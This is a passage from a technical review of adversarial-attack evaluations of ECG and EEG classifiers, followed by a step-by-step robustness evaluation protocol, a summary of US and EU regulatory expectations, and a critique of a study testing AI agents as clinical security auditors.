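|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.89 | 84.89 | 83.33 |
| 0.005 | 85.56 | Not reported | 77.33 |
| 0.01 | 84.89 | 61.33 | 67.33 |
| 0.03 | 84.00 | Not reported | 30.22 |
| 0.1 | 74.67 | Not reported | 3.56 |

At a budget of 0.01, 100 steps of PGD caused no net loss of accuracy, while 100 steps of MI-FGSM lowered it by more than 23 points, so PGD missed many adversarial examples. FGSM and the smooth attack even raised accuracy slightly, to 86.67% at 0.01 and 86.44% at 0.1, so they clearly weren't finding the worst changes either.

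The MI-FGSM result also limits robust accuracy at larger budgets, so robust accuracy at 0.1 is at most 61.33%, not 74.67%. Applying this limit from 0.01 upwards lowers the robustness score from 83% to about 73%, even if MI-FGSM finds no further adversarial examples at larger budgets.

CASLCNet's final layers may explain why PGD is less effective against it. Each unit in these layers outputs the largest absolute difference between its inputs and a set of stored values, so the gradient passes only through the input with the largest difference. After six such layers, the gradient of a class's score usually passes through only one of the 512 features. An adaptive attack could replace the maximum with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

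Running MI-FGSM at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 on both CASLCNet and an NSR network is a simple experiment that could overturn the claim, but it is missing. Chen and colleagues took the NSR accuracies from the earlier paper, so the 30-point lead comes from comparing accuracy under an attack that worked on one network with accuracy under an attack that largely failed on the other. CASLCNet might keep some or all of its lead under MI-FGSM, since MI-FGSM might also lower NSR's accuracy more than PGD does.

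Even a real accuracy of 75% at a budget of 0.1 might not be desirable. On a lead that peaks at 1.5 mV, this budget allows changes of 150 µV. Two of the nine CPSC2018 classes are defined by a raised or lowered ST segment, and a smooth 150 µV change can create either sign.

The MIT-BIH evaluation is more convincing. At a budget of 0.1, PGD reduced accuracy to 85.26% and was stronger than FGSM and MI-FGSM. At 0.3, accuracy fell to 23.24%, as expected from a working attack. The reported score of 91.03% covers only budgets up to 0.1, although the paper gives the maximum as 0.3. Over the full range, the score would be about 78%.

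Chen and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the accuracy under every attack, which makes these checks possible. They also acknowledge that CASLCNet takes a lot of computation and that they did not study how each lead affects robustness. Their design limits how much the final layers can magnify a change, but not how much the earlier layers can, so it does not certify robustness to changes in the ECG itself.

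### Claims that the attacks don't test

Jia and Liao write that CPR "matches the certified robustness" of randomised smoothing. Their evidence is that both methods have an F1 score of 0.632 under the smooth attack. They computed no certificates, so the result shows only that the two methods did equally well against one attack.

They also offer a proof that CPR ignores changes outside the heartbeat's waves. They argue that training does not push the network to use the background, because the loss penalises only errors in reconstructing the waves. But the background can help to reconstruct the waves, so training can still lead the network to use it. Even if the proof were correct, an attacker could still alter the waves themselves.

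The experiment does support the narrower claim that CPR raises F1 under the smooth attack from 0.532 to 0.632. Adversarial training with the same attack reached 0.712 and needs no extra computation at diagnosis. CPR may be faster to train, but the paper gives no training times. PGD at the same budget would be a useful next test, since it can find jagged changes that the smooth attack can't make.

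Wiedeman and Wang's main claim is about uncertainty. One version of their ensemble, which also feeds filtered signals to two of its networks, labelled only 5.6% of PhysioNet recordings correctly under PGD at a budget of 50, but it was usually uncertain when it was wrong. They count an outcome as good if the system is right and certain or wrong and uncertain, and they average the rate of good outcomes over all thresholds for "uncertain". This rate was 67.7% for this version and 17.5% for an ordinary ensemble.

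Wiedeman and Wang adapted PGD to the ensemble by targeting a different network at each step. But the attack only pushes the networks away from the true label, so they can end up at different wrong labels. The uncertainty score measures disagreement between the networks, so it can reveal such an attack. An attacker who knew about the score would push all three networks towards the same wrong label. Until someone tests that attack, the result shows only that the ensemble can detect attacks that aren't designed to avoid detection. Wiedeman and Wang acknowledge that their method needs testing against other attacks and in more realistic clinical conditions.

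### Testing on familiar or outdated attacks

Hossain and colleagues trained and tested ECG-ATK-GAN on the same six attacks. On MIT-BIH, they report 98.4% accuracy under PGD and 71.9% under HopSkipJump, the label-only attack. The 71.9% can't be the share of all beats classified correctly. Normal beats make up 91% of the test set, and the classifier got only 44.8% of them right under HopSkipJump, so it was right on at most half of all beats.

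The results for the four classes imply that about 44% of labels were correct. The reported 71.9% matches the average of four yes-or-no accuracies, one for each class. A misclassified beat still counts as correct for two of the four classes, so this average halves the error rate.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the low result to heavy noise in the HopSkipJump examples, and they state no limit on the noise's size. But HopSkipJump keeps only inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so accuracy should have been close to zero if they had run it on the finished classifier. They may have computed the examples on an earlier version of the network, and they don't say whether they recomputed them after training. If they didn't, the PGD figure also comes from a transfer attack and is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with white-box access. Running PGD again on the finished classifier would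 test that robustness directly.

The ADT study shows how much this can matter. It tested each defence with adversarial examples computed on an undefended network and on the defended network itself. The figures are accuracies under the smooth attack. Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients of the outputs with respect to the input. Defensive distillation is ADT without the adversarial examples.

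| Defence | Examples from an undefended network | Examples from the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8 | 42.2 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| NSR | 83.6 | 73.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| ADT | 86.3 | 82.7 |

Jacobian regularisation appears to help a great deal until the attacker uses the right network, and then it does nothing.

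ADT's own accuracy is harder to interpret. Its developers copied the AF and noise recordings to balance the classes before randomly splitting the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing. For each AF recording in the test set, there was therefore about a 90% chance that the training set contained an identical copy. AF and noise recordings made up more than a quarter of the data, so the overlap could noticeably raise accuracy, with or without an attack.

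They also report that accuracy under PGD fell and then levelled off as they raised the budget from 5 to 25. But the attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could not change a voltage by more than 20, and the tests at budgets of 20 and 25 were identical. Running the attack with more steps would show whether accuracy really levels off.

The developers didn't run their label-only boundary attack on the defended networks, reasoning that it would always succeed. It would if the changes to the signal could be any size, but measuring how large a change the attack needs would still show whether ADT makes the network harder to fool.

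### A strong evaluation: compressed EEG networks

Rehman and Shafique tested two EEG networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, on nine people, and trained each version three times. Their PGD attack used five random starts and 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. In a pilot test, 10, 20 and 50 steps all left accuracy at 37.36%, so longer runs of the same attack would have added little.

The table shows their results for EEGNet at a budget of 0.005. Guessing would give 25%.

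| Version | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 57.39 | 22.83 |
| 50% of weights removed | 58.38 | 23.60 |
| 70% of weights removed | 25.96 | 24.01 |
| 8-bit, no retraining | 57.42 | 22.57 |
| 8-bit, retrained | 57.45 | 22.52 |

The network with 70% of its weights removed has the highest accuracy under attack, but only because it is close to guessing. Rehman and Shafique point this out and don't count the network as robust.

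They attacked a simulated version of the 8-bit networks that lets the gradient pass through the rounding, much as BPDA does. To check for masked gradients, they then attacked the 8-bit networks with examples computed on the 32-bit network. The 8-bit network that had not been retrained kept 22.78% accuracy on these examples, slightly more than under the direct attack, so this check gave no sign of masked gradients.

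They also ran the 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. For EEGNet, the labels from the Jetson matched those from the simulation on 97.4% of clean inputs and 97.8% of adversarial ones. This check matters for any medical device because developers may test attacks on software that differs slightly from what patients use.

Removing half the weights made attacks transfer slightly less well. Rehman and Shafique measure this by dividing the accuracy lost to the transferred attack by the accuracy lost to a direct one. For attacks transferred from the original EEGNet to the pruned one, the ratio was 0.963, which means accuracy was about 24.9% under the transferred attack and 23.6% under the direct one. The difference appeared in all nine people but was too small to be a useful defence.

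They ran no gradient-free attack. This matters less than it would in a test of a defence, because they conclude that compression leaves the networks vulnerable. A stronger attack could find more errors or reveal differences between the versions, but the errors that PGD found would remain. They limit their conclusions to one dataset, two networks, particular kinds of compression and digital attacks on preprocessed signals.

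The main gap is that perturbation budgets lack physical units. For a channel with a standard deviation of 10 µV, a budget of 0.005 standard deviations is 0.05 µV. If a recorder stores voltages in steps larger than 0.1 µV, rounding would erase such a change, so the attacker would need access to the signal after preprocessing.

The scale also makes the result hard to compare with Bindra's attack on EEGNet, in which a budget of 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than 6 points. Rehman and Shafique used a budget of only 0.005, and accuracy fell by almost 35 points. Bindra doesn't state which norm was used. If it was ℓ2, that could explain much of the difference, because changing all 24,750 values in one of Rehman and Shafique's inputs by 0.005 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.79, well above Bindra's 0.05.

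### When another team repeats the test

The ADT study also tested NSR independently, on data that Ma and Liang had not used. Under PGD computed on the defended network, NSR kept 71.0% accuracy, compared with 39.1% without a defence. This is good evidence that NSR's benefit is not limited to its developers' data or code, although the attack was again an ordinary gradient one.

Ma and Liang found that NSR did better than adversarial training, but the ADT study found adversarial training ahead by more than 7 points. The two studies also disagree about Jacobian regularisation, which equalled NSR on CPSC2018 at a budget of 0.01 in Ma and Liang's tests. The ADT study took its settings for NSR and Jacobian regularisation from Ma and Liang's work on other data, and better settings might have improved the results of both methods.

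Ma and Liang's results for adversarial training also show that their PGD attack could miss adversarial examples. One small adversarially trained MIT-BIH network had 57.1% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, but 24.5% under the smooth attack. PGD could have made every change that the smooth attack made, so it missed adversarial examples for at least 32% of the heartbeats. On a network of the same design trained with NSR, PGD was the stronger attack, so comparing the two training methods under PGD probably overstated the robustness of adversarial training relative to NSR.

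Jia and Liao re-tested CardioDefense, a 2021 defence that removes noise from the ECG before classification. Its F1 score under the smooth attack was 0.384, below the 0.532 of a network with no defence. They suggest that the denoiser leaves smooth perturbations in place, but this doesn't explain why CardioDefense did worse than no defence. They give no details of how they set it up, so the result may partly reflect their implementation. Like the ADT developers, they were comparing a rival method with their own.

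## What does a complete robustness evaluation of a medical signal classifier require?

A complete evaluation attacks the whole system, from the raw signal to the alarm, with the strongest attacks that fit its threat model. It reports the results in clinical terms, such as how many patients with atrial fibrillation the device would miss. Regulators in the United States and the European Union list adversarial examples among the threats to medical AI, but let manufacturers choose the attacks and budgets.

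### The 2019 checklist

Much of the protocol below comes from the checklist in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide, which sorts its items into three groups. The first covers severe flaws, such as a vague threat model or the lack of an adaptive attack, any of which can invalidate a robustness claim on its own. The second covers common pitfalls, such as leaving out gradient-free attacks, which can hide a weak defence. The third applies only in special cases. For example, anyone who invents a new attack should first try it on a classifier already known to be weak. Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations that later proved wrong.

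Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on the list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not. They also expected the common flaws to change. Evaluators should therefore check whether each item could reveal a fault in their particular test, and look for faults that aren't on the list.

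### The protocol, step by step

The pass conditions below apply to the evaluation, not the classifier, so a classifier can do very badly in an evaluation that passes every step.

1. **Claim and threat model.** State what the classifier should withstand, with numbers. For example: an attacker who knows the whole system and can change each stored voltage by up to 10 µV can hide AF in at most 10% of the recordings that the detector gets right. Nobody can refute a claim without a limit. The step passes if an outsider could tell from the statement whether a given altered recording refutes or counts against the claim.

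2. **Whole pipeline.** Include the filter, the scaling, the network and the rule that triggers the alarm. Suppose that a watch raises an alarm only if at least five of six successive recordings look like AF. An attacker has to alter only two recordings to hide AF, but five to fake it. The step passes if the software under attack gives the same outputs as the real device on a shared set of recordings.

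3. **Test data.** Use a patient-level split, so that the network can't gain by recognising people. Include the devices and patient groups for which the manufacturer intends the product. The step passes if no patient or duplicate recording appears on both sides, and if there are enough positive patients for the precision that the report claims.

4. **Clean performance and natural noise.** Measure errors on unaltered recordings, then add real baseline wander and electrode noise at realistic levels. These results show what happens without an attacker. The step passes if the clean results agree with the manufacturer's figures, or if the evaluator can explain the difference.

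5. **Budgets.** Give them in microvolts, and justify them by comparison with recorder noise and the smallest features that matter for the diagnosis. The step passes if every budget has a norm and a unit, and if the tested range extends far enough for accuracy to collapse.

6. **White-box attacks.** Run gradient attacks through the whole pipeline with at least two losses. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starts have worked well. They also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The step passes if doubling the number of steps and, separately, the number of starts yields almost no new errors.

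7. **Plausible changes to the signal.** Add smooth perturbations, slow drift and slight stretching in time, plus a single prepared waveform if the attacker would inject a signal. A small limit on each voltage excludes many changes that wouldn't alter a cardiologist's reading. The step passes if each limit has a clinical justification and the altered leads of a 12-lead ECG remain consistent with one another.

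8. **Adaptive, gradient-free and transfer attacks.** Write down why each part of the system might stop an attack, and design an attack that gets around it. Several versions of the same attack add little: the basic iterative method, for instance, is almost the same as PGD without the random start. The step passes if an experiment has tested each of these explanations and a recording counts as correct only when every attack fails on it.

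9. **Fault checks.** Remove the defence and confirm that the attack now succeeds, then plant known adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. A broken attack and a robust classifier otherwise give the same result. The step passes if the attack finds nearly all the planted examples and the evaluator can explain every recording on which only a gradient-free attack succeeded.

10. **Certificates.** Compute them where the network is small enough, since they give a lower bound to set beside the upper bound from attacks. The step passes if the proof covers the same system, norm and budget as the attacks, and no attack succeeds on a certified recording.

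11. **Clinician review.** Instead of pairing each altered trace with its original, as Han and colleagues did, show the clinicians one trace at a time, in random order, and mix altered traces with unaltered ones. The clinicians don't know which is which or what the network answered. The unaltered traces reveal how often clinicians disagree with the labels anyway. The step passes if they give altered traces the original label about as often as unaltered ones.

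12. **Code and settings.** Release the trained model, the attack code, all the settings and the result for each recording. Carlini and colleagues ask for a single command that runs the full defence on one input. They note that the researchers who re-tested nine defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A manufacturer that can't publish its model can give an outside team access under a confidentiality agreement. The step passes if that team reproduces the main result.

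### Clinical measures

When a disease is rare, the errors that matter most have little effect on accuracy. About 9% of the PhysioNet recordings show AF, so a detector could miss every case and lose only about 9 points of accuracy. The report should therefore give two figures for each class, with and without an attack. For AF, these are sensitivity (the share of AF recordings labeled AF) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other recordings labeled AF). The evaluator has to run separate attacks for the two figures, because an attacker pushes recordings in one direction to hide AF and in the opposite direction to fake it.

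A complete evaluation also converts false-alarm rates into workload. If a monitor classifies a recording every ten minutes, a false-alarm rate of 5% means about seven false alarms a day, and 30% means about 43.

Missing AF usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the ranking of two detectors can depend on how the evaluator weights the two errors. In this invented example, the evaluator runs the same attacks against both detectors on 76 AF recordings and 508 Normal ones, and counts a missed case ten times as much as a false alarm.

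| Detector | Missed AF | False alarms | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 50 | 86 | 410 |
| B | 20 | 150 | 170 | 350 |

Detector B makes almost twice as many errors but does less harm. The ranking reverses if a missed case has less than 6.25 times the weight of a false alarm, so clinicians should set the weights before anyone sees the results. The attack should use the same weights. An AF recording mislabelled as Noise may lead only to a repeat recording, while one mislabelled as Normal may end the investigation. The evaluator should therefore try every wrong label and record the most harmful one the attack can produce.

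Some detectors abstain on doubtful recordings and refer them to a clinician. Suppose that under attack a detector labels 40 of 76 AF recordings correctly, refers 20 and misses 16. Sensitivity is 71% if the evaluator leaves out the referrals, 53% if they count as failures, and 79% if the clinician catches all of them. A report needs all three counts, because any one of these percentages can mislead. Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how much clean accuracy the detector loses as it rejects more inputs. An attacker who wants to overload a clinic can aim for referrals instead of wrong labels, so the evaluator needs to test that attack separately.

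Reporting results by patient group and device can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the average, but small groups give very imprecise estimates. If the classifier remains correct under attack on 5 of 10 AF recordings from an older device, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%. The evaluator should report such a result with its interval and not claim that the classifier is as robust on that device as on others.

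### A worked report

Han and colleagues tested on a tenth of the PhysioNet data, including about 76 of its 758 AF recordings. The table shows an invented report for a detector tested on 76 AF recordings, each from a different patient, with attacks that can change each sample by up to 10 µV. Each attack row counts the recordings that the detector still classified correctly under that attack and all the attacks above it.

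| Test | Recordings still labelled AF | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68 | 89% |
| PGD with two losses | 49 | 64% |
| Smooth perturbations | 48 | 63% |
| Adaptive attack on the noise-removal step | 42 | 55% |
| Gradient-free and transfer attacks | 40 | 53% |
| Certified at 10 µV | 12 | 16% |

Under the combined attacks, the classifier still correctly identifies 40 of 76 AF recordings, a sensitivity of 53%. The exact binomial 95% interval is roughly 41% to 64%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take around 385 AF recordings, or twice as many for the same precision in men and women separately. If some patients contributed several recordings, the uncertainty would be larger, because results for recordings from the same person tend to be similar.

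The interval accounts for chance in which patients were tested, but not for attacks that nobody tried. A stronger attack can only lower sensitivity, so robust sensitivity among similar patients is still probably below 64%, the interval's upper end. But such an attack could push sensitivity below the interval's lower end. Only the certificates provide a lower bound, which for similar patients is about 8%, the lower end of the interval around 12 of 76.

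The report may therefore claim that:

- these attacks reduced sensitivity from 89% to 53% at 10 µV;
- robust sensitivity on these 76 recordings lies between 16% and 53%;
- the detector fails the claim in step 1, because the attacks hid AF in 28 of the 68 recordings that it had classified correctly, or 41%.

The 53% figure is a share of recordings, so the report can't claim that the detector resists 53% of attacks. It also can't claim that the device will miss 47% of patients with AF, which would happen only if someone attacked every recording. If someone attacked one AF recording in 100, overall sensitivity would fall by less than half a percentage point. The report also can't extend the result to a budget of 25 µV, another recorder or a later version of the software.

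Before publication, the evaluator should find out why the gradient-free and transfer attacks fooled the detector on two recordings that every white-box attack had missed, and improve the white-box attacks. The error count should also reflect the clinicians' review. If the clinicians no longer see AF in two of the 28 altered traces, those two aren't errors, and sensitivity is 55% until the evaluator finds a better attack on the same recordings.

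### When less is enough, and when to test again

A researcher who only wants to show that a classifier is vulnerable can stop after one successful attack, as long as the altered recordings keep their true labels. A developer who makes no claim about adversarial robustness can report performance on clean recordings and under natural noise, and state that nobody has tested the classifier against attacks.

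An ordinary network with no defence also takes less work to evaluate. The adaptive attack is then little more than PGD through the preprocessing, though one gradient-free attack is still worthwhile because undefended networks can also have masked gradients. A claim of robustness needs a strong test even when the risk of attack is low, but a low risk may be a good reason not to add a defence at all. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and would not do much harm.

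The evaluator should retest the classifier after any change that affects the path from signal to alarm, such as retraining, compression, a new filter, a different alarm threshold or a new electrode. The evaluator should also retest when a new attack breaks similar systems. The first step can be to run the saved adversarial recordings through the new version. If any still cause errors, the weakness remains. If none do, the evaluator has to compute new recordings, because the old ones were computed against the earlier version.

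In the United States, a manufacturer can describe certain future changes to an AI model in a predetermined change control plan and so avoid a new submission for each one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). Such a plan would be a sensible place to list the attacks and budgets to use in testing every updated model.

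### What regulators ask for

The main American document on device security is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), nonbinding guidance from 3 February. Its section on testing recommends, among other things, that manufacturers test their protections against the threats they have identified, test the device with malformed and unexpected inputs, and have testers try to break into it. Manufacturers should report how independent the testers were from the developers. For some of these tests, they may also report the name, version and settings of each tool. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release at intervals that match the risk, for example every year.

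That section doesn't name any adversarial attack on a model or give a budget. It mentions "robustness" under malformed and unexpected inputs. An adversarial ECG is a valid file with ordinary voltages, so tests with malformed files are unlikely to find one. Adversarial examples would come under the tests of identified threats only if the manufacturer had included them in its threat model.

Guidance specific to AI is still provisional. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft marked "not for implementation", although MedTech Dive reports that the agency's device centre plans a final version. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft's list of AI threats includes model evasion, the use of inputs crafted to make a model err. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance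 Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* links the list to submissions for "cyber devices", a legal category that roughly covers devices with software that can connect to the internet. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to AAMI CR515:2025, a guidance document on machine-learning medical devices, for help with threat models.

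Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that manufacturers must address where appropriate, but it specifies no attack algorithm, perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale.

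These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Medical devices belong to Annex I, so the August 2028 date applies to them, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms. The amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I but left medical devices where they were. An EEG classifier sold for recognising emotions outside medicine could face the earlier date, because Annex III covers emotion recognition.

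A device on the market by August 2028 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the amendment's preamble. Taylor Wessing adds that the AI Act and the medical device rules will both apply, though the European Commission can limit duplicate requirements.

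### AI agents as clinical security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who could carry out such an evaluation. In June 2026, Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could do a simpler audit. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, and could run up to 40 commands. It had to calculate a Security Posture Score from 0 to 100:

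$$100\,(0.35\,s_F + 0.25\,s_M + 0.20\,s_C + 0.20\,s_B).$$

Here $s_F$ measures resistance to FGSM, $s_M$ measures how hard it is to tell from the model whether a particular patient was in its training data, and $s_C$ measures how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. $s_B$ measures how many steps it takes to change the model's prediction by moving a patient's data towards the nearest patient with the opposite outcome.

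Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs with results close to the reference values, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47. Agents can therefore follow a precise specification cheaply and reliably, which would be useful for repeating a fixed set of attacks after each software update. But the instructions included pseudocode for every attack, so the study didn't test whether an agent could design one.

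The score is a poor measure of adversarial robustness. It includes neither PGD nor an adaptive attack. Its FGSM step uses the gradient of a substitute logistic regression, because four of the six models are built from decision trees and have no useful gradients. Two of these models got a perfect $s_F$. Eniolade acknowledges that they may be robust or that the substitute may have pointed the attack in useless directions.

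The formula is also lenient. $s_F$ is 1 minus the drop in AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. If the attack reduces a perfect model to guessing, its AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and $s_F$ is 0.5, although the paper describes such a model's score as near zero. A model with an $s_F$ of zero and full marks elsewhere scores 65, which is enough for the verdict "conditional" instead of "not recommended".

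The budget has the same problem with units as the budgets in many ECG studies. For the breast cancer data, it allows a change of up to 0.15 in every raw measurement. The average area of a cell nucleus ranges from about 140 to 2,500, while average smoothness ranges from about 0.05 to 0.16. The attack can therefore change smoothness by more than its whole range but can hardly change area.

None of the six models takes a waveform as input, and the score comes from an earlier preprint by Eniolade that has had no independent peer review. The marking scheme also discourages agents from looking for a better attack. Suppose an agent suspected the substitute, ran a stronger attack on a model with a perfect $s_F$ and found a true value of at most 0.5. The agent's total would be 17.5 points below the reference value, and it would get 0.3 out of 1 for the more accurate audit.
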